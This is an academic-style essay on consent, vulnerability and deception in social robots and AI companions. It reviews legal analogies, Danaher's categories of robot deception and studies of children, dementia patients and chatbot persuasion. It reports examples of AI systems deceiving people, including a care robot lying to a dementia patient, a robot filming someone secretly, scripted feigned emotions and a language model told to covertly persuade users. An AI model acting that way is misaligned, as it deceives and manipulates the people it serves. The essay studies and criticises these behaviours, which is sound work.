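Berzuk and colleagues describe the problem with information in terms of *congruence*, the match between how a robot presents itself, what it can do and what its user believes about it. For example, a robot that is only tracking the position of a woman's face may seem to hold her gaze, and she comes to feel that it is listening with interest. They argue that some mismatch is unavoidable because social robots work by getting people to respond to them as living things. A leaflet can correct what she would say about the robot, but the false impression may return whenever the robot looks at her.

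They claim that someone can know she is facing a machine and still, perhaps unconsciously, fail to absorb that fact fully, which is different from mistaking the robot for a living being. Awareness at every level of the mind is a much higher standard than doctors apply to their patients. Someone who knows that an injection is safe may still flinch at the needle, and nobody would call her uninformed. If the woman knows that the robot is only tracking her face, the warmth she feels when it looks at her doesn't make her uninformed either. That warmth could still affect her decision, so the argument depends heavily on the claim about choices.

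Berzuk and colleagues point to a combination of automation bias (the tendency to regard a computer's answers as more objective than a person's) and the trust people give to a companion. People can ignore a spreadsheet without feeling rude, and they can suspect a friend of having an ulterior motive. They might find it harder to do either with a robot that seems both friendly and impartial. Berzuk and colleagues write that, however well informed the user is, "it cannot be consent if the decision was not truly ...".

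The experiment by Zonca and colleagues gives this some support, since people moved further towards a humanoid robot's estimates than towards those of a computer or another person. But adults in other experiments mostly ignored robots that were plainly wrong about the length of a line. The pressure is stronger in some situations than in others, so it is hard to accept a general verdict on every decision a user makes.

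### What the argument borrows from law

Berzuk and colleagues write from a Canadian perspective and also draw on British and American law, though rules differ between countries. They use the law mainly for ideas about what people must know before others can hold them to an agreement.

A contract requires a *meeting of the minds*, which means that all parties understand the essential points of the agreement. In *Scammell v Ouston*, an English case from 1941, the judges found no contract in a deal to buy a van "on hire-purchase terms" because the parties had never settled what those terms were. A robot has no mind with which to agree, but it can act as a go-between for a company, as a ticket machine does. Courts have limited what companies can do through such machines. In *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking*, a driver injured in an automatic car park had no fair chance to read a clause before the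 machine gave him his ticket, and he could not have argued with the machine about it. The court held that the clause did not bind him.

Social robots complicate informed consent because people may treat a robot as a companion and still make allowances for it as a machine. In the Manitoba obedience experiment, some participants under social pressure from a robot gave up trying to reason with it and kept renaming files because they thought it could not respond to an objection.

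Courts also presume that people know whom they are dealing with when they meet in person. In 1878, English judges held that a firm had no contract with a swindler who had ordered its handkerchiefs by letter under a name much like a respectable company's. In *Lewis v Averay*, nearly a century later, a man pretending to be a well-known television actor bought a car with a worthless cheque. The judges held that there was a contract, because the seller had meant to deal with the man in front of him. Berzuk and colleagues argue that this presumption fails with a robot, since meeting one tells people little about its sensors, software or the company behind it.

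The analogy is loose, because people who get a care robot usually make their agreement with a company or local government, often on paper, and not with the robot. But people tend to judge what they are dealing with by its appearance, which is a poor guide to what a robot is.

Many of these agreements are *contracts of adhesion*, which customers must accept unchanged or go without the product. Berzuk and colleagues worry about parents who believe their child needs a particular robot and therefore accept terms that release its maker from responsibility. Courts rarely let people out of bad contracts, but in 2020 the Supreme Court of Canada refused to enforce a clause that would have made an Uber driver in Ontario take his dispute to arbitration in the Netherlands, at a cost he couldn't afford.

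Berzuk and colleagues take from medicine the rule that a patient must understand the information as well as receive it. One of their cases is *Reibl v Hughes*, which the Supreme Court of Canada decided in 1980. John Reibl had a stroke after an operation on an artery in his neck. His surgeon had not made that risk clear, and the court said the surgeon should have made sure Reibl understood him, because Reibl had some difficulty with English.

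This comparison is the most useful of the four, because most people can't assess a care robot or an operation without an expert's help. But courts have mostly limited the standard to medicine and research, and a shop doesn't have to obtain informed consent before it sells a talking toy. Berzuk and colleagues propose an ethical standard for robots, which Canadian courts have not adopted.

### Does all social influence void consent?

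If any social influence on a decision made consent invalid, people could hardly consent to anything. A patient may agree to a blood test partly because the nurse is kind. *Forms and conditions*, an encyclopedia entry on consent (Simmons, 1998), lists coercion, undue influence, exploitation and unfair bargaining advantage among the things that make consent involuntary. These are all ways of taking advantage of someone, which being agreeable is not.

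The tendency to see human traits in robots can't by itself invalidate consent. Carli and Najjar (2023), in *A Vulnerability-oriented Impact Assessment*, argue that designers can't fully control this tendency, let alone eliminate it, because it is part of being human. If it invalidated consent, no adult could validly agree to live with a social robot, even if she wanted one and understood it well.

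Berzuk and colleagues don't go as far as this conclusion. They say most forms of influence may be entirely benign, and that designers should above all avoid compromising people's decisions about whether to interact with a robot at all. They also suggest limiting false impressions to matters that have little bearing on consent. For example, a woman who wrongly thinks her robot enjoys her jokes can still make a sound decision about tablet reminders, but her decision to confide in it is much less sound if she wrongly thinks it keeps her secrets.

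People can validly consent to an influence they won't be able to resist. A surgical patient can agree to an operation before she is anaesthetised. People buy tickets for sad films knowing that they will cry, and some pay a personal trainer to push them harder than they would push themselves. In each case, they decide before the influence starts, knowing roughly what it will do and when it will end. Someone who accepts a care robot may also decide before it starts to influence her, but she may have little idea how it will affect her habits, and often no date is set for it to leave.

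We can use the law of undue influence to tell harmless influence from the kind that should worry us. If a patient makes a large gift to his doctor, a court may presume that the doctor took advantage of him. The doctor can rebut this by showing that the patient made up his own mind, typically after independent advice. An owner's decision to keep a robot would be similarly suspect if she made it while the robot pleaded with her and she had nobody else to ask, but much less so if she had talked it over with a friend away from the robot.

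A robot also can't sway a decision that people make before they meet it. At that stage, the pressure comes from other people. Palmier, Rigaud and colleagues (2024), in *Identification of Ethical Issues and Practice Recommendations*, reviewed 25 publications on the ethics of robots and similar systems that coach older adults about their health. They found concerns that the prospect of cheaper care would pressure older people to agree, and that some might have to accept a device to receive other benefits.

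The two problems that Berzuk and colleagues describe are therefore likely to be worst at different times. When the robot first arrives, the user knows least about living with it but is not yet attached to it. A year later, she knows what living with it is like but may be too fond of it to judge it objectively.

### Consent on the first day, and a year later

In *Some limits of informed consent*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill explains why permission given at the start covers so little of what follows. People consent to an action under a particular description, and their consent doesn't automatically extend to what the description implies or to what the action causes. At Alder Hey, a hospital in Liverpool, parents agreed to the removal of tissue from their children's bodies and later learned that the hospital had taken whole organs. Organs consist of tissue, but O'Neill thinks the parents were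 right to say they had never consented to that.

The same is true of consequences. Martin agreed to reminders, which may have helped cause a habit of letting the robot decide things, but he didn't consent to the habit because nobody had described it to him. A longer consent form wouldn't solve the problem. O'Neill points out that a description can always be more detailed, and that too much detail overwhelms the people it is supposed to inform.

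One-off consent can therefore authorise only what someone described to the user in terms she understood, such as reminders at fixed times or recordings that go to a named welfare worker, and not habits nobody mentioned or functions the company adds later. If an update lets the robot recommend products, the company needs to ask again, just as the car park couldn't rely on terms that reached the driver too late.

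O'Neill thinks consent matters because it gives people reasonable assurance that nobody is deceiving or coercing them. She denies that its value comes from protecting autonomy, because consent procedures protect timid and conventional choices as much as independent ones. Her solution is therefore to give people a limited amount of accurate information, with easy ways to ask for more and to withdraw their consent later.

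The right to withdraw consent suits robots quite well, because a robot can be returned, whereas an operation such as removing an appendix can't be undone. However, an owner may know that she is free to return her robot and still find the thought unbearable. Nobody has coerced her, yet her right to withdraw protects her less than it did on the first day. *Is respect for autonomy defensible?*, a paper on O'Neill's work, accepts her criticism of how medical ethicists connect consent with autonomy but finds her solution inadequate. O'Neill's solution seems to miss the case of a user who slides into a dependence that she would have rejected, because this can happen without any deception or coercion.

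**Renewed consent** deals with some of this. Canada's national policy on research with human participants, *TCPS 2* (2022), defines consent as "free, informed and ongoing". Palmier and colleagues recommend regularly asking users of robot coaches for their consent and reminding them about the technology, since some forget how the robot works or even that it is there. A renewal can also cover habits that nobody foresaw, if the person asking describes them. Martin's daughter might say, "The robot has been choosing your food since June, and you haven't spoken to Frank since August. Do you want to go on like this?"

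Renewed consent authorises the arrangement only from then on. It doesn't remove the effects of the user's attachment to the robot, so she should discuss renewal away from the robot, with somebody who won't gain from her answer. Renewal can also become routine, since a user who has to tap "I agree" every Monday will soon stop reading what she is agreeing to.

**Tacit consent**, which people infer from the lack of an objection, is much weaker. *Informed Consent and Genetic Information* (O'Neill, 2001) calls it "too capacious", because it could cover everything a person fails to protest against. People may stay silent because they haven't noticed something, are tired, or think they have no alternative. Tacit consent can reasonably cover small acts that a person can see and easily stop. If a robot rolls into the living room and its owner glances up and goes on knitting, she probably doesn't mind.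 But her silence about a gradual change in her bedtime is almost no evidence that she consents to it, because she may not know about it.

**After-the-fact consent** is more controversial. Donald VanDeVeer thought it "surpassingly mysterious" how consenting later could give up a right a person held earlier. Chwang disagrees in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, but warns against equating later consent with gratitude. For example, a woman may be grateful that her sister read her diary, because it led to help she badly needed, and still insist that her sister had no right to read it.

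However that dispute is resolved, a company shouldn't let a robot influence its users and count on their approval later. It can only guess what they will say, and those who would have refused have already lost the chance to do so. The robot may also have helped to produce any approval given after a year. If an owner learns how the robot has influenced her and says she is content, that is a good reason to let the influence continue, but it does little to justify the company's failure to ask her first.

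### Should a robot ask first?

Sarathy, Arnold and Scheutz (2019), in *When Exceptions Are the Norm*, consider smaller decisions, such as whether a robot waiter may take a diner's plate. They argue that researchers should teach robots to recognise consent in everyday encounters. They borrow their categories from tort law, which deals with wrongs between people even if they have no contract. Most of their own examples involve people.

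| Kind of consent | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Actual | The person is willing | A woman holds out her glass and asks for water |
| Apparent | The person hasn't agreed, but someone reasonably believes that she has | A man shakes the hand of a colleague who, unknown to him, objects to touch |
| Presumed | Nobody asked, but someone reasonably believes that the person would agree | A bystander pushes a child out of the way of a car |
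| Constructive | The law allows the act even if the person objects | A police officer makes a driver wait at the scene of an accident |
| Reluctant | The person goes along without really wanting to | A passenger says nothing when a taxi takes a route with painful associations |

Actual consent is a state of mind, so a robot can only infer it from signs. A diner may push her plate away because she has finished, or because she wants to rest her elbows on the table. Sarathy and colleagues want robots to watch for refusals too, such as the diner picking up her fork as the robot reaches for her plate. They also want robots to be able to suppress automatic movements once someone withdraws consent.

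These categories work well for actions that people can see and stop, but less well for influence that builds up over months, because the user has no particular moment at which to wave the robot away. Presumed consent would be especially easy to abuse. A company might say that any reasonable user would want to eat more vegetables, and use this to justify steering her towards them. Sarathy and colleagues set strict conditions for such claims, such as that the contact was minor and customary, but homes with social robots don't yet have well-established customs to appeal to.

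Reluctant consent seems the most relevant kind for care robots. Saying yes may be enough legally, but Sarathy and colleagues think a decent driver would notice that a passenger who agreed to a route was distressed, and suggest another. A care robot could similarly notice that its owner sighs and looks away whenever she agrees to exercise, and offer to drop the subject for the day.

A robot that always stopped when told to would still give its owner only part of what people usually want from consent. In *Consent, Interaction, and the Value of Shared Understanding*, Healey (2022) criticises the idea that consent is only a way to control what others may do. He imagines a wife who can raise a physical barrier whenever her husband tries to have sex with her against her will. She has complete control over whether they have sex, but something is badly wrong with the marriage because her refusal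 means nothing to him. Healey argues that people in close relationships also want others to recognise their consent and be guided by it.

A robot that waits at the bedroom door until its owner says "Come in" gives her control, but it doesn't wait out of respect for her. This hardly matters if the robot is a vacuum cleaner, but it matters more if the robot is a companion that presents itself as a friend, because its waiting then suggests consideration it doesn't have. The people who programmed it to wait may respect her, and for most purposes that may be enough.

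### Consent to what?

In the talk *Deconstructing consent in human-robot interaction* (2022), Lintvedt, a legal researcher in Norway, asks, "Consent from whom; how; and to what?" Lintvedt's chapter *A Critical Analysis of Consent in Human–Robot Interaction* (2024) argues that research on robots often leaves these questions unclear. Researchers use "consent" and "informed consent" interchangeably and focus on information privacy, but robots also have bodies and can intrude on people physically.

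A form about who may see a robot's video doesn't cover whether the robot may enter the bathroom, lift its owner by the arm or wake her at seven. In the European Union, data protection law sets conditions for valid consent to the use of personal data and lets people withdraw that consent. Physical intrusions are visible, so a competent person can often object on the spot. Influence on a person's habits has neither safeguard, because no form covers it and she may not notice it. If O'Neill is right that consent to something under one description doesn't extend to other descriptions of it, agreeing to one of these things never amounts to agreeing to the others.

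Lintvedt concludes that valid consent to AI-driven robots may be hard or even impossible to obtain, because the robots' intentions and capabilities are so difficult to understand. Lintvedt also argues that consent is often not the appropriate concept, since people could only give a simple yes or no.

This may be too strict a standard for consent. People agree to operations and mortgages that they only partly understand, and we usually treat their consent as valid if they grasp the main risks. But Lintvedt is right that consent isn't enough. Manson and O'Neill (2007), in *Rethinking informed consent in bioethics*, describe consent as a way for people to waive particular rights and duties. A patient's consent to surgery matters because the surgeon would otherwise have no right to cut her. If a company has no duty to refrain from steering its customers, they have nothing to waive by consenting.

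O'Neill also observes that nobody asks individuals to consent to the purity of their tap water, because everyone has to drink the same water. Governments could likewise set some standards for all social robots and let individuals decide whether to have one. That would keep an important part of consent. A competent woman who wants a robot shouldn't need an official to approve her choice, and one who dislikes robots should be able to refuse without losing her home help.

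### A robot for an autistic boy

Some people can't decide alone whether to accept a social robot's influence. Berzuk and colleagues examine a 2012 study in which Syamimi Shamsuddin and colleagues had an autistic boy interact with NAO, a small humanoid robot, for about 15 minutes. The boy showed fewer of the behaviours associated with autism than in his classroom and made more eye contact with the robot than with his teacher. Shamsuddin and colleagues took this as support for using the robot to encourage interaction.

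One short session with one child is very weak evidence of a benefit. NAO was new and probably exciting to the child, and a classroom full of other children is more demanding. Shamsuddin and colleagues also noted the risk of "permanent attachment" and that a child might come to prefer robots to people. The effects may last only if the sessions continue, so the families most likely to see a lasting benefit may also face the greatest risk of attachment.

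The purpose of the treatment is to change the boy's behaviour, so his parents at least know that the robot is supposed to influence him. They still need to know which behaviours it is supposed to change and for whose benefit. More eye contact might help him talk to people, or it might mainly reassure the adults around him while requiring a lot of effort from him.

Even so, Berzuk and colleagues doubt that the parents can be adequately informed. The parents may feel they have to accept the maker's terms and may not understand what the robot records. Their son may tell it things he wouldn't tell an adult, without realising that other people could hear them. His parents can consent to the recording on his behalf, but he would probably still feel betrayed if he found out.

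The boy's own wishes count too, even if he can't consent. Research ethics distinguishes consent from *assent*, a sign of willingness from someone who lacks the capacity to consent, and *dissent*, a sign of unwillingness. Canadian policy gives dissent more force than assent. The University of Alberta's *Assent, Dissent and Third-Party Consent on Behalf of Others* explains that assent isn't enough without the consent of an authorised third party, but researchers must respect signs that a person doesn't want to take part. The Government of Canada applies the rule on dissent to children who can show what they want verbally or physically, even if a parent has already agreed.

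That rule is hard to apply to this kind of therapy. A child who looks away from the robot may be asking to stop, but looking away may also be one of the behaviours the therapist wants to reduce. If the therapist treats it only as a symptom, she could override a refusal without knowing it. Someone who knows the child well should therefore describe in advance how the child says no, and should be able to end a session. An ethics board may insist on these protections in a study, but no board supervises a family that buys a robot for use at home.

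### Companion robots and dementia

Dementia raises a different difficulty, because the person could once decide for herself and may have left instructions. *Ethical concerns with the use of intelligent assistive technology* (Wangmo, Lipps and colleagues, 2019) reports interviews with 20 doctors, researchers and other professionals in Switzerland, Germany and Italy about robots, sensors and similar devices. The interviewees thought that if a patient could no longer decide, a relative or other proxy should decide for them, knowing what the device does and what the patient would have wanted.

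Most also favoured advance directives, in which people state their wishes while they still can. These work best for choices that people can picture. One interviewee gave the example of whether he would want someone to be able to find him if he got lost in a forest. Deciding at 65 whether to cuddle a robot seal at 85 is much harder. A retired engineer might write that he wants no mechanical pets and later be happiest with one on his lap. His family would then have to choose between following his instruction and letting him keep the robot.

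The interviewees recognised that people with dementia may withdraw earlier consent, in words or by showing distress. They proposed that carers watch for agitation and stop using the device if it seems to upset the patient. One said that such patients can decide only for the present moment, as in "I don't like this robot", but that carers must respect this decision too. The publications that Palmier and colleagues reviewed differ on the role of proxies. Some would let a spouse or child consent for a very vulnerable person, while others hold that the final decision lies with the user.

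It makes sense to give a patient's refusal more weight than her agreement. A carer who wrongly takes the robot away deprives her of some comfort but can bring it back tomorrow, while one who wrongly leaves it forces something on her that she can't escape. Her refusal needn't be permanent. If she pushes the robot away on Monday and reaches for it on Tuesday, the carer should follow her wishes on both days.

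When people can't give informed consent, their apparent agreement to a robot can be hard to interpret. Under the Government of Canada's *Research Ethics Board* guidance, researchers should seek assent from people of any age who can't consent but can express their wishes. But some of the professionals in Wangmo and colleagues' study feared that patients would mistake a pet robot for a real animal and so show no sign of objecting to it. A woman who happily strokes a robot cat because she thinks it is real may not be agreeing to a robot. One doctor felt that using such robots meant deceiving patients, while another interviewee thought the patient's comfort was what mattered.

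A proxy may therefore have to decide whether she should live with a mistake that nobody can explain to her. Consenting on her behalf is easier to defend if the robot clearly calms her and does little else. It is much harder to defend if the robot also records her or replaces visits, especially if the proxy would otherwise have to visit. In that case, someone with no stake in the decision should share it.

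### Can a robot make someone vulnerable?

The law already recognises children and people with dementia as vulnerable. DiPaola and Calo (2023), in *Socio-Digital Vulnerability*, criticise the law for usually treating vulnerability as a status a person either has or lacks. In the United States, for instance, children have special protection against data collection until they turn 13. A man who turns to alcohol after a trauma may be much easier to exploit than a level-headed teenager, but he belongs to no protected group. DiPaola and Calo prefer the bioethicist Florencia Luna's view that vulnerability is "a layer and not a label". Everyone is vulnerable at times, and circumstances can add or remove layers.

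Companies can also add layers of vulnerability by design. DiPaola and Calo call people's susceptibility to interference in technology-mediated environments *socio-digital vulnerability*, and they distinguish three forms. *Decisional* vulnerability concerns what people choose, as when a company offers a paid service at the hour when customers are least able to resist it. *Social* vulnerability concerns their relationships, including those with machines that imitate people. *Constitutive* vulnerability concerns who they are. DiPaola and Calo admit that this form is more speculative, and imagine a company encouraging someone to think of himself as an outdoor type so that it can sell him camping gear. In *Making Vulnerability*, Tseng (2025) likewise argues that people can become vulnerable to varying degrees, and gives the example of social robots that engage people's emotions to get them to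 disclose sensitive information.

Some owners of Sony's original robot dog, Aibo, held funerals for theirs after the company stopped making parts. The later version cost $2,900 in the United States and needed a $300 yearly subscription to a service that lets the dog "grow" and "develop", so Sony had a financial reason to keep owners attached. An owner who has come to love her Aibo is vulnerable to a price rise in a way she wasn't when she bought it, even though her age, health and competence haven't changed.

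The case of the companion chatbot Replika shows how a focus on status can go wrong. Berzuk and colleagues attribute the end of its erotic conversations to a lawsuit, but DiPaola and Calo, whom they cite, describe an order from Italy's data protection authority, which was worried about children. The company apparently responded by ending these conversations for everybody. The change caused great distress among adults whom nobody had classed as vulnerable.

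Checking a person's competence on the first day therefore isn't enough to establish consent. Martin was a competent adult when the robot arrived, but he was also grieving, and after a year he had fewer friends to consult. His grief and his having fewer friends both made it harder for him to judge the robot, and the robot may have been part of the reason he had fewer friends.

Still, fixed categories have advantages. A shop can check a customer's age but not how lonely he is, and a rule that might cancel any agreement made in a low mood would make it unclear which agreements were valid. A company that tried to protect its users by tracking their loneliness would also collect the information it needed to exploit them. DiPaola and Calo themselves warn against exaggerating companies' power over consumers, since companies have an incentive to overstate it to advertisers.

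Status may therefore remain the more practical way to decide who needs a proxy. The idea of layers is more useful for deciding when to ask a competent person for consent again. A bereavement, a hospital stay or a major software update can change how much her original consent should count, and a relative or social worker can notice such events without the robot's help.

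## Does telling people that it is a machine protect them?

Most owners of social robots already know that their robot is a machine, so they learn nothing from a notice saying "This is a machine". Bang Chun-ja prefers her Hyodol doll to people, so she clearly doesn't think it is a person, and nobody would mistake a palm-sized robot meerkat or a talking lamp for a human being. The notice might inform some people with dementia and some very young children, but they are also the least likely to understand or remember it.

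Any owner, even one who knows that her robot is a machine, may not know what it can sense or where its recordings go. She also may not know that it is trying to change her mind about something, or who gains if it succeeds. Martin, the invented widower, has always known that his robot is a machine, but in one version of his story he doesn't know that a supermarket pays for its advice.

People who call for transparency don't always say which of these facts they want companies to disclose. Under a set of British principles for robotics, for example, designers should not use deceptive design to exploit vulnerable users, and should make a robot's "machine nature" transparent. Sharkey and Sharkey (2020), in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, call this a step in the right direction but want a more detailed account of what counts as deception and when it is wrong.

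### What a robot can mislead people about

The philosopher John Danaher sorts robot deception by its subject matter. Danaher, in *Robot Betrayal*, distinguishes three kinds.

- **External state deception** is about the world outside the robot. A diagnostic robot might give a patient a false impression of his health to tempt him into treatment he doesn't need.
- **Superficial state deception** suggests that the robot has an ability or feeling it lacks. A robot might seem to look at someone with eyes that can't see.
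- **Hidden state deception** conceals an ability the robot really has. A robot might turn its eyes away from someone while a concealed camera goes on filming.

Telling people that a robot is a machine helps mainly with superficial state deception, in which the robot seems to have a capacity it lacks. It helps only to some extent, because some machines can see and people still won't know whether this one can. It also doesn't correct a false diagnosis or reveal a camera. A patient who is given a false diagnosis needs a second opinion, and a person being filmed needs a list of the robot's sensors.

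Danaher adds that, whatever the kind of deception, people should ask "whose motives do the robot's signals really serve?" He names this question after Cyrano de Bergerac, who writes love letters for a handsomer man, Christian, in Edmond Rostand's play. Roxane falls in love with the writer of the letters and learns too late that he is Cyrano. A robot's affectionate remarks also have an author, who may or may not wish the listener well. The same concern led Cameron and colleagues to add the deployer to their account of trust.

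### Does a robot that acts sad deceive anyone?

Danaher and the Sharkeys disagree most about displayed emotion, such as Hyodol's scripted complaint that it has waited all day for its owner.

Danaher thinks such displays are usually not deceptive. Nobody can look into another person's mind, he argues, so his partner has to judge his love for her by how he behaves. If his behaviour is consistent and rich enough, she is entitled to believe he loves her. Danaher applies the same standard to robots and calls this view *ethical behaviourism*. He doesn't think that lacking a biological body or a brain should outweigh the evidence of behaviour. Some people with hydrocephalus, a build-up of fluid in the skull, lack much of the usual brain tissue, and nobody regards their feelings as fake for that reason.

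Ethical behaviourism is a claim about evidence, not a claim that robots actually feel anything. People can still be mistaken about a robot. Painted eyes don't prove that it can see, and an affectionate robot that sometimes acts against its owner's interests may be a false friend. But Danaher thinks we should discover such mistakes by observing more of what the robot does, not by assuming that it has no inner life.

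The Sharkeys reply that current robots have no feelings, so anyone who believes that a robot cares about her has been deceived, even if nobody intended it. The viceroy butterfly has no intentions, yet it fools birds because it looks like a butterfly they can't eat. Care homes give ordinary baby dolls to people with dementia, and some of them try to feed the doll or give up their own bed for it, though the toymaker never meant to mislead them. Tom Sorell and Heather Draper count something as deception only when someone deliberately creates the false belief. By their standard, the robot seal Paro deceives nobody, because its makers don't intend people to think it is a real seal.

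On Hyodol, the Sharkeys have the better case. When a neighbour says she waited all day, her words are evidence because they usually depend on how she spent the day. The doll's remark comes from a script its maker wrote for every buyer, and we know this without looking for a hidden inner state. Danaher could reply that the doll's behaviour is too limited to show love, but he calls such limited affection merely incomplete or unsophisticated, which seems generous for a sentence a company wrote in advance. His argument would be stronger for a robot that behaved like a friend in every way for years.

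The Sharkeys think such illusions are wrong when they do harm, but not in every case. People enjoy magic shows, and there is evidence that robot pets such as Paro improve the wellbeing of vulnerable people. The Sharkeys expect two sorts of harm. People who believe that a robot cares may neglect their human relationships or confide in it unwisely. People who believe that it understands the world may give it work it can't do. For example, a robot minding a child might not be able to tell whether she has picked up scissors for a craft project or to poke them into a toaster.

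Some of these harms result from false beliefs held by people other than the user. A son may visit his mother less because he thinks her robot keeps her company, even if she understands what it is. An education authority may put robots in charge of classrooms even though the teachers understand the robots' limits. Telling users that the robot is a machine would not help in either case, so relatives and the organisations that buy robots need accurate information too. *Social robot deception and the culture of trust* (2021) argues that the long-term consequences of robot deception deserve more attention because human cooperation is based on trust.

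Danaher is much stricter about hidden abilities, which he regards as a form of betrayal. He borrows from the philosopher Avishai Margalit, who contrasts "thin" relations, such as a purchase, with "thick" ones, such as friendship. Thick relations rest on a shared history and a sense of belonging, and they carry duties of loyalty. Danaher argues that a company that sells a robot as a companion takes on some of these duties. A robot that secretly records its owner is worse than a website that does the same, because the robot encouraged her to treat it as a friend.

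Danaher also argues that if the friendship was fake from the start, we can't easily explain what is specially wrong with betraying it. But people condemn a con man who courts a widow for her savings more harshly than an ordinary thief, because his affection was false. We can therefore accept Danaher's view of the camera and still agree with the Sharkeys about the script.

### What people object to

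In *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, Rosero, Dula and colleagues (2024) tested Danaher's categories on 498 people recruited online. Each person read one of three stories.

In one story, a care robot tells Maria, who has late-stage Alzheimer's, that her husband will be home soon, although he died three years ago. In another, a robot helping a shop worker called Anita carry a couch complains that it will be sore tomorrow, so she tells it to stop and asks a colleague to help. In the third, a cleaning robot in a holiday rental secretly films a guest.

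| Judgement | Lie to Maria (external) | Complaint to Anita (superficial) | Secret filming (hidden) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval, from −100 to 100 | 23 | −39 | −75 |
| Deceptiveness, from 0 to 100 | 62 | 60 | 78 |
| Said the robot's behaviour was deceptive | 55% | 55% | 73% |

People found the lie and the complaint about equally deceptive, but on average they approved of the lie and disapproved of the complaint. Many justified the lie by saying it spared Maria pain or prevented harm. So people judge a robot's deception partly by its purpose, as the Sharkeys recommend.

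More than half the readers thought the robot's complaint was deceptive, while 22 per cent said it wasn't and 23 per cent were unsure. This gives Danaher little support, since he would mostly excuse such a display. However, the story stated outright that the robot couldn't feel anything. Someone who met such a robot in a shop wouldn't have been told this, and might never ask herself whether it was deceiving her.

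Readers also assigned responsibility differently depending on the story. In the filming story, 111 people said that the owner or manager of the property was deceptive too, and 16 named the programmer or maker. In the other two stories, roughly three quarters thought nobody besides the robot had deceived anyone. People seem to ask Danaher's Cyrano question readily when they find a hidden camera, but much less often when a robot expresses a feeling. An owner whose doll says it missed her may therefore not think about the person who wrote the line.

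With only one story for each category, we can't be sure that the categories explain the differences. Most people would object to secret filming in a bedroom whether a robot or a smoke detector did it, and most would forgive a nurse who told Maria the same lie. Some readers may also have been judging a different behaviour, because only 60 to 72 per cent clearly identified the one the researchers had in mind.

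### Telling children what a robot lacks

Early attempts to correct children's ideas about robots mostly failed. Researchers showed children how a robot worked, let them control it, or introduced it as a machine instead of a friend. The children still saw it as a companion or attributed thoughts and feelings to it. In *Transparency about a robot's lack of human psychological capacities*, van Straten, Peter and colleagues (2020) suggest that learning about a robot's motors doesn't contradict children's beliefs about its feelings, because they can believe both that people built it and that it has a mind.

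van Straten and colleagues therefore told children directly what the robot's mind lacked. They had 144 Dutch children aged eight and nine spend about 12 minutes each with a Nao robot, which played a guessing game about sports, told a story and danced. An experimenter interrupted 14 times. With half the children, she explained that Nao lacked some human capacity, such as emotion, self-awareness or an understanding of other people. After the story, for example, she said that someone had put it into Nao's computer beforehand. With the other half, she talked for just as long about unrelated matters, such as the dragons and wizards in fairy tales. The robot said the same things to everyone.

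A second researcher then asked the children about Nao, and they answered on a scale from 1 to 5.

| What the children rated | Told what Nao lacks | Not told |
|---|---|---|
| How humanlike Nao is | 1.6 | 3.5 |
| How alive it is | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| How similar it is to them | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| How much it felt like being with someone | 3.5 | 3.8 |
| Trust in Nao | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| Closeness to Nao | 3.8 | 3.9 |

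The explanations greatly changed what the children believed about Nao but only slightly changed how they felt around it. They trusted it a little less, and the slight difference in how close they felt to it could be due to chance. Most of the children who had just been told 14 times that Nao lacked a human mind still liked it and felt as if they had company.

The largest effect is probably an overestimate, because some of the questions about human qualities closely matched what the experimenter had said, and the children may partly have been repeating it. That makes the lack of an effect on closeness more interesting, since a child who wanted to give the expected answer could easily have said that Nao wasn't really a friend.

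The researchers also didn't tell the children that an assistant in the room was controlling Nao. The experimenter asked the children not to distract her from her work, without saying what it was. The researchers told the classes afterwards that the robot didn't work by itself. Until then, even the well-informed children could have known a good deal about Nao's mind without knowing that somebody was operating it.

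In a later experiment, reported in *Transparent robots* (2023), 276 children aged eight to ten met a robot that either told them it was a machine without human psychological capacities or left this out. The children who were told this trusted the robot less and felt less close to it. Much of this difference was statistically linked to their seeing the robot as less human.

So the explanation reduced closeness when it came from the robot but not when it came from the experimenter. Perhaps hearing a robot say that it can't feel anything makes it harder to feel close to it than hearing the same thing from a person. But the results might also differ because the larger experiment could detect a smaller effect, or because its robot also talked about being a machine. Van Straten and colleagues had chosen not to have the robot give the explanation, because a robot that explains that it has no self-awareness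 seems to know a lot about itself.

Neither result means that honesty prevents children from befriending robots. The University of Amsterdam's *Children and robots future friends* (2021) quotes van Straten as saying that children may see robots as potential friends whatever they know about the robots' limitations. She regards this as fairly good news, because children may be able to benefit from such a relationship without being deceived. The same finding is discouraging for anyone who hoped that disclosure would prevent attachment.

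### People argue less with an AI

Research on adults raises the awkward possibility that knowing they are talking to a machine makes people easier to persuade. The evidence comes from text chatbots. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed they were talking to an AI chatbot, and the rest believed they were talking to another participant. A language model wrote all the replies, with instructions to persuade each person of the view opposite to their own.

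People who thought they were talking to an AI argued less and changed their minds more. Tomaino reports that they openly disagreed less often, used fewer negatives and fewer words such as "but" and "however", and gave fewer reasons for their own position. Tomaino thinks they were persuaded more because they argued less. Someone who defends morning exercise, instead of just listening, has to think of reasons for it, and these strengthen her original opinion.

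People seem to argue less with an AI because they don't expect to change its mind. In pilot studies, participants rated AI as harder to persuade than a person. Many said it couldn't really hold an opinion, or that programmers had fixed its position in advance. According to Tomaino, changing another person's mind is satisfying, so people put effort into it when they think they might succeed.

Further experiments support this explanation. People who were told that the AI could be persuaded argued with it more, and its advantage shrank. The same happened when people had the explicit goal of persuading their partner. The AI also lost its advantage when it sent a single message that people couldn't answer. This last result is evidence against the idea that people simply find AI more credible or neutral than a human, because a more credible source should also be more persuasive in a one-way message.

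Not every study finds that the label matters. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* describes research in which talking to a chatbot weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories whether or not they recognised it as an AI. The topic may explain why the results differ, though nobody has tested this directly. A chatbot can offer facts about a conspiracy theory, but few facts can settle whether mornings are better for exercise.

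Even so, neither study suggests that the label protects people from persuasion. Sabour and colleagues' participants presumably also knew that they were consulting a chatbot, but a chatbot with a hidden aim still led many of them to make harmful choices.

Tomaino's finding may not apply to robots. The experiments compared an apparent AI with an apparent human, but a robot's owner rarely doubts that she is talking to a machine. A robot may also seem more open to persuasion than a text chatbot, because it nods and looks at her as she speaks. But the people in the Manitoba obedience experiment who stopped trying to reason with the robot behaved as Tomaino would predict, although they were taking orders rather than discussing an opinion.

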